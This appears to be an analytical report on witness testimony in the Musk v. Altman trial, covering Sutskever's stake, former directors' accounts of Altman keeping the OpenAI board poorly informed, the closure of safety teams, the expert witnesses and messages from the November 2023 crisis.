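Eddy's questions suggested that Toner might have favored a competitor. She asked about Toner's past association with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had been linked to Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. She also asked about an article Toner published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and at one point Sutskever had expressed support for the idea.

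These answers make Sutskever an unlikely partner in a plan to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, and they are weak evidence that Toner had one. Sutskever said the proposal came after the firing, when the directors urgently needed new leadership, and he had no direct knowledge of earlier contact between Anthropic and any director.

### What helped OpenAI's defense

Sutskever told the jury that Musk received no special promises in return for his donations, WIRED reported. According to Wang, he said there was never a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He added, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure."

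Sutskever also explained why the founders had looked beyond donations. In August 2017, OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at an international video game competition. He said the win led to the realization that further progress would require "a big computer," one comparable to the human brain. Donations had brought "reasonable success," but not enough. The founders considered "lots of outlandish ideas," including for-profit ones. Sutskever said Musk did not object to a for-profit structure but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests.

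Outside court, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said Sutskever had shown that there were never "any promises made that could form the charitable trust." Savitt's claim goes further than the testimony. Sutskever could speak only about promises he had made or heard, so he could not rule out a private assurance from Altman to Musk.

Emails from September 2017 show that Musk wanted a commitment from the founders. In the message threatening to cut off funding, which is on The Verge's list, he told them to leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and demanded "a firm commitment to stay." Zilis then told him that Brockman and Sutskever were willing to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not leave to do something else. But the guarantee she described was about the two men staying, which is different from a promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit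 arm.

Sutskever's testimony was still valuable to OpenAI because he had taken part in the negotiations and had no obvious wish to protect Altman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026) described his appearance as favorable to the company. According to WIRED, it helped both sides because it also supported Musk's argument that Altman was the wrong person to lead a lab that might create AGI.

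### His $7 billion stake

Sutskever still owned shares in OpenAI when he testified. At the deposition he followed Agnolucci's instruction not to say what they were worth, although Molo argued that the amount was relevant to Sutskever's possible bias. At the trial he confirmed to Musk's lawyer that they were worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Reuters reported that the stake had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025. WIRED valued OpenAI's for-profit arm at $850 billion, so he held a little over 0.8 percent of it.

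Sutskever's shares gave him a reason to want OpenAI to win, because Musk was asking the court to undo the structure that made them so valuable. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, because he had received no bills and did not "know who else it would be." He said, though, that he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone at the company. These interests call for some caution about his testimony that Musk received no promises.

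Sutskever's testimony that he had accused Altman of lying is more believable because it helped the side that threatened his own fortune. But he also had interests opposed to Altman's. He heads an OpenAI competitor that investors last valued at $32 billion, according to CTech, and a lawyer for OpenAI said he remained estranged from Altman and Brockman. Neither can explain the memo, which he wrote before he left OpenAI.

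Musk's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake. That status usually lets lawyers ask leading questions of a witness they called. She refused, but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him because of what she called his "unique position."

Sutskever's shares in OpenAI may also have influenced his change of side in 2023. In a message from the days after the firing, Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. Heath took the $4 billion difference as the value of Sutskever's holding. If OpenAI had collapsed, he could have lost much of that. Molo asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his equity. Sutskever said, "I was not concerned."

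Sutskever's vote to fire Altman put the same shares at risk, which counts against the idea that money guided him throughout. But he had not foreseen the staff revolt, so he may not have realized how much he could lose until after he voted. At the trial he gave a more personal reason for wanting to save OpenAI: "I felt like I put my life into it."

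## Former directors on what the board was told

Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis were all on OpenAI's nonprofit board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zilis left in 2023, before the board fired Altman. Toner and McCauley voted to fire him. All three testified, partly from first-hand knowledge, about what Altman had told the directors or kept from them.

McCauley joined the board in November 2018. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI because its structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. She described the nonprofit directors' job as "to oversee the for-profit underneath us," and they depended on its chief executive for much of what they knew about it. Directors in that position may have no way of noticing when the information they receive is incomplete. McCauley said the board lost confidence that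 it was hearing enough to make informed decisions, according to TechCrunch.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Lopatto reported that Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. According to the Daily Journal, she said the board as a whole found out through social media. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role."

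Zilis described more alarm, saying the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened "without any semblance of board communication." This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Lopatto, Peters and Field report in *OpenAI*, The Verge's running page on the company, that the directors discussed it at a board meeting. "Entire board" cannot be literally true, since Altman was a director.

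Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) places the directors' alarm while OpenAI was preparing the release. That is probably a mistake, because the directors did not yet know about the release and so could not have objected to it.

The accusation that Altman failed to tell the board about ChatGPT's launch beforehand has the best support of any made against him. Toner and Zilis each knew firsthand whether she had been told, and McCauley confirmed in her deposition that the failure to inform the board was one reason for the firing. But they accused Altman of an omission, not a false statement. How serious the omission was depends partly on how important the launch looked before ChatGPT's enormous success. The episode is strong evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed and weaker evidence that he was dishonest.

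### The startup fund

In deposition excerpts that Heath published, Toner said the directors found out by chance that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund. Adam D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to find out, and the replies revealed that Altman owned the fund.

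The directors first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund and lending its engineers' time and expertise to the fund's companies, but the benefits might go elsewhere. The directors then turned to Altman's failure to tell them about his role in the fund. He was supposed to be an independent director, which Toner defined here as one "with no financial interest in OpenAI."

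Altman told the jury that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had been general partner, the party that manages a fund, only temporarily, and linked this to his being the only executive without OpenAI equity, Lopatto reported. If that is right, Toner's description of a "financial stake" may overstate what he stood to gain. His account does not explain why the directors had to learn about his role from a dinner conversation. They knew first-hand that he had not told them, but Toner qualified her description of the ownership with "as I understand it."

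The fund was probably not the primary reason for Altman's removal, though Lopatto called it that in live coverage of Toner's video. Toner said there was no single cause, and the fund is not among the six incidents that McCauley confirmed in the part of her deposition that Heath published.

### What Altman said about safety

Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She and McCauley knew about the incidents behind this accusation in different ways.

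The former directors' strongest evidence that Altman was dishonest concerned three enhancements to GPT-4. He had assured the directors directly that the enhancements had been approved, but the approval records Toner requested reportedly did not support this. He might still have been careless or badly briefed rather than dishonest.

The directors knew only that Altman had not told them about the GPT-4 test in India. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft had released a version of the model without approval from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board. Altman's silence counts against his honesty only if he knew about the release at the time, but it is unclear when he learned of it.

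The directors knew least about GPT-4 Turbo, for which they relied on screenshots of other people's messages. Reports of their testimony are also inconsistent. Piedmont Exedra reported Toner as saying that OpenAI released the model without a safety review and that Altman told the board it needed none. Murati said he made that claim to her and that the review went ahead. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* merged the episode with the India release. Murati is the better witness on whether the review took place, because she dealt with it herself.

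### Toner's paper and the fight over board seats

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks," which are ways to get around a model's safety rules. The paper also presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2024). Altman asked to speak to Toner. She testified that he was worried about the paper's content because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. It was reasonable for a chief executive to raise this with a director.

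The accusation of lying concerns what Altman then told Sutskever. According to Lopatto, he said another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner should resign, but McCauley said she had never done so. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner "should obviously leave the board," and that this was one of the reasons for firing him.

McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, and Sutskever knew what Altman had told him. Together they could show that Altman had said something false without relying on Murati, which makes this the strongest accusation that he lied. Altman's best defense would be that he had misunderstood something McCauley said. Toner took part in neither conversation, but she made the boldest claim about his motive, saying in a 2024 interview that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board.

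Altman would have had a practical reason to claim McCauley's support. Sutskever already disliked the paper and at one point favored asking Toner to leave. If Brockman had agreed too, McCauley's vote would have made a majority of four on the six-member board.

Toner's deposition also describes an earlier attempt to remove a director. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had agreed that a director's conflict of interest became unacceptable if the director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models. Quora was not training such models, but in April 2023 Altman nevertheless emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director was making communication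 inside OpenAI difficult.

Toner and Altman agreed by phone that he would first talk to D'Angelo about the problem. She later found out that he had either never had the conversation or had complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She suspected that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. Toner had read the emails and taken part in the call, but she knew about any conversation between Altman and D'Angelo only secondhand, and she inferred the motive.

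The board was also deadlocked over new members. The candidates discussed included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer that Altman had been "dragging his feet" and said Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. McCauley said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns." A chief executive can prefer business experience without deceiving anyone, so this dispute is better evidence of Altman's attitude to oversight than of his honesty.

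The same is true of his proposal to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to rejoin the board. Toner called the idea a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence." But Altman had told the directors about it in advance and dropped it when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Heath published these passages in January 2026, and it is unclear how many of them the jury saw.

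### "A pattern of behavior"

Toner told the jury that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause," Fortune reported. The pattern included what she called Altman's "manipulation" of board processes, according to Field.

She had explained the reasoning more fully in the 2024 interview. Whenever the directors raised a concern, Altman could offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", such as that it was not a big deal or that somebody had misinterpreted it. After years of this, the four who fired him decided that they could no longer believe what he told them. A long series of misunderstandings is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single one. The directors also did not need to prove a particular lie, because losing trust in their chief executive was reason enough to act.

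The strength of the argument depends on the list of incidents behind it. In 2023 the directors were collecting complaints, partly from executives who were unhappy with Altman, and nobody was listing the times he had kept the board properly informed. People who already distrust a colleague tend to read ambiguous events as deception. Some of the incidents, such as the India test, might not have looked dishonest if the directors had investigated them further.

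McCauley used harsher language, saying the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She blamed his behavior for "repeated crisis events," which came every few months, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

In Lopatto's account, McCauley also testified that people were copying Altman's "pattern of lying," which had produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit." Atkins (2026) used a shorter version of the phrase in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. McCauley was not an employee, and The Mendocino Voice described the toxic culture as something the board "was hearing about." Her testimony shows what people inside OpenAI were telling the directors. The trial coverage doesn't name any employee who copied Altman or give an example of a lie that one told, so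 this is among her weakest accusations.

In the published excerpt, a lawyer described each of the six incidents and McCauley agreed that it had been a factor, usually with a single word. Her answers show that she accepted the list, but the lawyer chose which incidents to include and how to describe them.

### Zilis's ties to Musk

Zilis, the director closest to Musk, testified in person. She became an informal adviser to OpenAI in 2016 and met him there. She later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink, where she still works. She and Musk have four children.

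Zilis's oldest children, twins, were born in 2021, while she was an OpenAI director. She and Musk had agreed to keep it confidential that he was the father. Zilis said she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet told her it was about to report this, and that the board then decided she could stay. But Brockman testified that he first learned about the children from media reports, though he trusted Zilis to manage any conflict of interest, Wang reported. By either account, Zilis had kept a major conflict of interest from her fellow directors, much the same fault Toner found in Altman over the startup fund.

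Zilis also passed information to Musk. In OpenAI's early years, this was partly what the other founders wanted. California Insider described her as a trusted liaison, and she said that people brought her "tricky topics" to raise with Musk when he was in a good mood. But she kept informing him after he left the board in February 2018. She asked whether he wanted her to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself from the founders, and he wanted her to stay close.

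Altman invited Zilis to join the board after that exchange, and she joined in 2020. She testified that as a director she never discussed her OpenAI work with Musk. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that her relationship with Musk had put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did," but he did not say in that remark when she had done so. The clearest evidence of this dates from before she was a director, so it does not contradict her testimony, though it gives reason to doubt how separate she kept the two roles.

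Zilis's memory was another weakness in her testimony. She now recalled some messages she had not remembered at her deposition, and said she had since reviewed the documents many times. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis personally.

Even so, not all of Zilis's testimony favored Musk. She considered Altman a friend, and after his firing she texted him that she cared about him "as a person first and foremost." She admitted that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. She had also voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk called the theft of the charity. She said she changed her mind about the deal after the ouster, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described his company as "below them, above them, around them." She took this to mean complete control and found it "terrifying."

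Zilis's other concern about Altman from her time on the board was a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he and Brockman had invested. She called it a "major bet on a speculative technology" and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She was questioning whether the deal made sense, though Piedmont Exedra presented this as a concern about candor. It also reported that the two men had disclosed their investments to the board and did not vote on the deal.

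### How much the directors' agreement adds

Several directors agreed that Altman was dishonest, but their agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems because they got some of their information from the same people. Field reported that Toner said the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. McCauley recalled receiving "dozens of pages of examples" from Sutskever, who had taken much of that material from Murati. Toner's and McCauley's descriptions of the GPT-4 Turbo episode add almost nothing to Murati's own account.

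Toner and McCauley had also discussed these events with each other. They decided on the firing together and jointly published an article in *The Economist* in May 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Similar wording in their depositions is therefore not surprising. Toner had told much of the same story publicly in 2024, so she did not invent it for her deposition, although Musk had already filed his first lawsuit when she told it.

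The directors' accounts of the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund and the false report about McCauley do not depend on evidence from Murati. The directors knew firsthand that Altman had not discussed the launch with them, and they learned of the fund and the false report through their dealings with him and one another. Zilis's support for the ChatGPT account is useful because she took no part in the firing and had no need to justify it. Her loyalty to Musk matters less because the other two former directors said the same thing.

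### How the board investigated and fired Altman

In the part of Toner's video that the jury watched on 7 May, a lawyer asked her how the board had reached its decision. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, Lopatto reported. They also had not looked at either man's personnel file or sought the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers. Toner sometimes smiled at these questions, apparently in frustration.

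The directors kept their discussions secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to stop them, and Toner had come to expect a plausible excuse for everything. But they could have asked Altman about specific incidents even if they did not expect to believe him. He might have given them a message or a witness to check. Because they did not ask, their findings are less reliable, especially on events they knew about only from others.

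Leaving out Microsoft and the investors is easier to defend, because the nonprofit's directors answered to its mission and did not need investors' permission to fire Altman. It was still a practical mistake, because Microsoft's job offers helped reverse the firing within days. Murati, whose complaints had helped bring about the firing, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted."

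The firing coincided with a tender offer in which employees could sell some of their OpenAI shares, according to TechCrunch's account of McCauley's testimony. This made things worse, because many of the staff had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman. McCauley also said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup," but she had not heard the calls herself.

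Toner also answered questions about the proposed merger with Anthropic and the idea of making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She said she had considered it worth discussing because all the board's options were "difficult." Sutskever, however, remembered her as the merger's strongest supporter.

McCauley doubted that the new board would be independent of Altman. She said in her deposition that he had previously proposed its chair, Bret Taylor, as a director. She also recalled, with some uncertainty, that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor, Taylor raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

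Zilis was troubled that the directors who voted against Altman had been "expelled." She was more concerned that the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate Altman's ouster had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after that review. The judge had barred OpenAI's witnesses from presenting the review as an independent investigation, so the company could not easily answer her criticism in front of the jury.

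TechCrunch reported that McCauley saw the failure of OpenAI's internal oversight as a reason for governments to regulate advanced AI more strictly. She said it was "very suboptimal" to leave such decisions to one chief executive when the public good was at stake.

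## A safety researcher and two experts on OpenAI's mission

On 7 May, shortly before the jury watched McCauley's video, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. Campbell had been neither an executive nor a director, and testified mostly about how the company had changed. *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (Swift, 2026) grouped her with the former directors as witnesses to a "toxic culture of lying." That phrase was McCauley's, and none of Campbell's quoted remarks accuses Altman of lying.

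### The closure of two safety teams

Campbell testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined, and that people there commonly talked about AGI and safety. Over time it became "more like a product-focused organization," TechCrunch reported. After the ouster, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice.

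Her main evidence of the change was that OpenAI had closed two teams. Her own team, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare for them. It was especially concerned that a few companies might come to control a disproportionate share of the world's AI capability. The Superalignment team worked on keeping AI far more capable than people under human control.

Reports of her testimony get several dates wrong. TechCrunch says she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021. She did join OpenAI that year, but to work on safety policies for the service that lets outside developers use its models, and she moved to policy research later. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* says the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams both existed when she arrived, but OpenAI set up the second in 2023.

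The Mendocino Voice dates the closures of both teams to the end of 2024, but they were five months apart. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team by 17 May 2024 and would fold it into its wider research, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The AGI Readiness team lasted until October. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz reported that the team's economic researchers would move under OpenAI's chief economist and the rest would join other teams.

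Each closure came as the team's leaders were leaving. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned within days of each other that May. The leaders' reasons for leaving support Campbell's account, although OpenAI could say that it was reorganizing after the departures and had not given up on the work. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. Brundage said the company had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish.

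The jury probably never saw Leike's explanation. Before the trial, the judge excluded a former executive's posts from 17 May 2024, which were almost certainly Leike's. Campbell could make a similar complaint in court because OpenAI's lawyers could question her about it.

Campbell said members of both teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. About half her team left the company. She told the jury it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work." She knew firsthand what had happened to her own team, but was less well placed to say how much safety research continued elsewhere at OpenAI after she left.

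### The GPT-4 test in India

Campbell also described the GPT-4 test in India that was on McCauley's list of reasons for firing Altman. She testified that Microsoft released a version of the model there through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She conceded that the model did not pose a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful," so that people would reliably follow its safety rules when more was at stake.

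Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, had described the episode to *The New York Times* in June 2024. He said that Microsoft began the test in 2022 and, as he understood it, did so without the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied at the time that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

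Madhyamam reported that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. That settles the main factual dispute in Campbell's favor, though it is unclear whether she knew about the release firsthand.

The episode is better evidence of a weak safety process than of dishonesty by Altman. Madhyamam, drawing on *The New Yorker*'s investigation, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without getting clearance or telling OpenAI's leadership. If so, Altman was not responsible for the release. McCauley heard about the release informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, so someone evidently knew by then, but Altman may not have.

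### Campbell's concessions

Campbell had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she feared OpenAI would otherwise "disintegrate" and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati and Sutskever had also supported his return to save the company. The number of signatures is poor evidence of how many employees trusted Altman, because at least one signer signed for a different reason.

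OpenAI's lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion," OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This helped OpenAI argue that Musk was not suing out of concern for safety. The comparison did not address her criticism, since a company can have better safety practices than a competitor and still fall short of its own commitments.

On cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI, TechCrunch reported. The Mendocino Voice reported that she also said the computing power OpenAI got through Microsoft was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." The two statements are consistent, because OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and an organization might work toward that without building AGI itself. OpenAI defended its for-profit arm by arguing that the mission required enormous investment,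 so her testimony challenged a central part of its case.

### Schizer and the facts he assumed

David Schizer, the former Columbia dean, testified later the same day as an expert. Most witnesses can describe only what they saw, heard or did. An expert may also give opinions, if the judge finds the expert qualified and the opinions relevant and based on a reliable method. Experts need no first-hand knowledge of the dispute, and a lawyer can ask them to assume certain facts and say what would follow. The jury can rely on the answer only if it finds that those facts are true.

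Schizer had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, but he had never testified as an expert. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, listed alleged actions by Altman and OpenAI and asked whether each was consistent with customary nonprofit practice, and Schizer almost always said no.

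Schizer's answer about GPT-4 Turbo shows how much such opinions depend on the question. Molo asked him about both an unreviewed release and a false statement that the model needed no review, but Murati's testimony supported only the accusation of a false statement. Schizer objected, saying that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. TechCrunch quoted him as saying that "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen."

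That reasoning does not apply to GPT-4 Turbo if Murati sent the model for review, as she said. Schizer could still reasonably object to the false statement alone, because a chief executive who misstates what the safety rules require makes them harder to enforce.

However, a false statement that a colleague catches in time is less serious than a release with no review. Because Molo's question combined the two, Schizer's answer did not show the jury how serious he would have considered the false statement by itself. His opinion also would not help the jury decide whether Altman had lied or misunderstood his lawyers.

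Schizer's testimony was better supported when Molo asked about products that OpenAI had launched without the board's knowledge. He said a chief executive who withholds such information is "a big problem." Toner and Zilis had both testified from their own knowledge that the directors did not hear about ChatGPT from Altman before its launch, so the jury could apply Schizer's opinion to that episode without relying on a disputed assumption.

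Even where the facts were solid, Schizer was giving an opinion about good governance. A board or chief executive can depart from usual nonprofit practice without breaching a charitable trust.

### The Microsoft deals and the $200 billion stake

Molo spent much of his time with Schizer on Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring, both of which gave Microsoft a larger claim on OpenAI's future revenue. Schizer testified that in both deals the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it was getting in return, and he questioned whether either deal was fair to the nonprofit. He could not criticize Microsoft's conduct because his expert report had not covered it and the judge had barred the subject.

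OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson pointed out on cross-examination that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know a nonprofit board's duties. That answers the objection about AI well, but it only partly answers the one about valuation. Schizer could say whether the directors had done enough to find out what the assets were worth, but without a valuation he had much less basis for saying that they had accepted too little.

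Jackson's main argument was that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had even more if its board had done its job.

The $200 billion figure is plausible. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) valued the company at $852 billion, which would make the nonprofit's 26 percent worth about $220 billion. But the nonprofit could be that rich and still have sold part of its assets too cheaply. To judge that, the jury would have needed an estimate of what the nonprofit would own if its board had negotiated different terms. The comparison might favor OpenAI, because the whole company might be worth far less without Microsoft's money. Schizer needed the same estimate to support his reply that better terms were available.

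OpenAI called its own experts on 13 May to answer Schizer. Musk had tried to limit the company to one expert on nonprofits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), but the judge refused because she was already limiting each side's time. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said that Schizer's testimony was repeatedly mistaken and that some of his opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. These objections weakened Schizer's doubts about the price more than his criticism of the process, since a board can fail to value a deal properly and still get a good one.

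Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, had studied the 100 largest US charities and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries. He said a subsidiary could be larger than its parent, citing the trust that runs a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey candy company. In most cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has.

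Hemel's figures show that OpenAI's basic arrangement is common, but Musk had largely accepted that already. According to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), he repeatedly testified that he did not object to a nonprofit having a for-profit arm with capped returns. Hemel's point about control was more relevant, but formal control is of limited use to directors who do not know what the subsidiary is doing, and the former directors complained that Altman had left them in that position.

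A third defense expert, the forensic accountant Louis Dudney, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. His evidence countered the accusation that OpenAI had misspent the money, but it did less to counter Musk's complaint about what OpenAI later did with the technology and organization the money had helped build.

### Stuart Russell and the limits on AI risk

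Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk a few days before Schizer. PC Gamer noted that he co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Wang reported that he charged $5,000 an hour, more than three times Schizer's rate. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI* is wrong to call him Musk's only expert, because Schizer testified later.

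Russell told the jury that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage." The Durango Herald reported that he expected that company's lead to keep growing. He saw a tension between safety and the race to AGI. He also described harms from AI that had little to do with AGI, including racial and gender bias, lost jobs, misinformation and psychological harm to some chatbot users, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

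This testimony helped Musk explain why it might matter who controls OpenAI. But OpenAI could also use it to argue that if the first company to reach AGI gains so much, a charity that wants a safe outcome has a reason to raise enough money to compete.

Russell said little about OpenAI itself. Musk's side had 30 minutes to question him, and *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026) reported that the first 20 were a general overview of AI's risks. The judge stopped him from speculating about jobs and struck out a remark about Anthropic's AI model Mythos. On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that he had not assessed the company's structure or its specific safety policies. His testimony therefore could not show whether OpenAI had broken its promises and had no bearing on Altman's honesty.

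The judge had rejected OpenAI's attempt to exclude Russell altogether, ruling that the power and risks of AI were directly related to Musk's theory of the case. The harder issue was human extinction, which Russell had discussed in his December 2025 deposition. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. If each year's risk were independent, that would amount to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued the numbers had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families.

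Musk's lawyers said that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates to show that the risk existed and did not adopt the numbers as his own. That concession made his opinion harder to defend, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has said that an expert cannot simply pass on other people's statements. The judge also found that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the estimates' value as evidence.

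Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. He argued that many experts considered extinction a real risk and told Judge Gonzalez Rogers, "We all could die because of AI." She answered that it was "ironic" for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite those risks, and that she suspected plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands either. She accepted that AI carries risks, but said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

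Her reason was sound, because neither of Musk's claims against OpenAI required the jury to decide how dangerous AI is. The limits also protected Musk, because Lopatto and Robertson reported that she kept out the safety details of specific products, including xAI's. But she allowed some questions on the subject because Musk had contrasted the motives of for-profit companies and nonprofits. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether the profit motive was a safety problem at xAI too, Musk said it was a problem across the board.

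The judge could not keep AI's dangers out of the trial entirely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the unresolved questions about them as a backdrop to the trial and reported that protesters against both Musk and Altman were regularly outside the courthouse. Musk had already told the jury that AI "could also kill everyone," so jurors heard the warning from a party to the case but not from the expert who had studied the question. A few hours after the argument with Molo, Musk mentioned the film *The Terminator* in his testimony. Gonzalez Rogers asked him to sum up its plot in one sentence, and he answered, "Worst-case situation is AI kills us all, I suppose."

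## Messages sent during the November 2023 crisis

The trial exhibits include text messages sent during the ouster, before the senders knew how it would end. Murati, Toner and Sutskever gave their sworn accounts much later, when they had had time to settle on an explanation of their own conduct. Musk's lawsuit could not have influenced the texts, because he first sued three months after they were sent. But the senders were in the middle of a power struggle, and most were writing to someone whose help they wanted. The public has seen only some of the messages. Field published the most detailed selection in The Verge.

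### The directors' two statements

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November, the day before they told him. It also made Murati interim chief executive. In their public announcement they gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board."

By Sunday, employees and investors were pressing the directors to resign and bring Altman back. The directors answered with a second statement, calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They wrote that his "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

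Toner and McCauley gave essentially the same reason under oath, so they did not make it up for Musk's case, but the passages Field quotes contain no examples. The wording is also milder than the Sutskever memo's, since a "lack of transparency" can mean leaving things out as well as lying.

Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was "not putting [her] name on this," apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement. Her refusal shows that she would not publicly support the firing, but it is not evidence that she thought the criticism of Altman was false, because much of the information behind it had come from her.

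### Murati's texts with Altman

Murati used her position as interim chief executive to try to bring Altman back. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that she planned to rehire both Altman and Brockman. In the texts, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours. At one point Altman told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept "a configuration," presumably a new arrangement for the board. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b." Plan b was probably the move to Microsoft. Altman later said he had decided on that move that Sunday evening, in a post reproduced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023).

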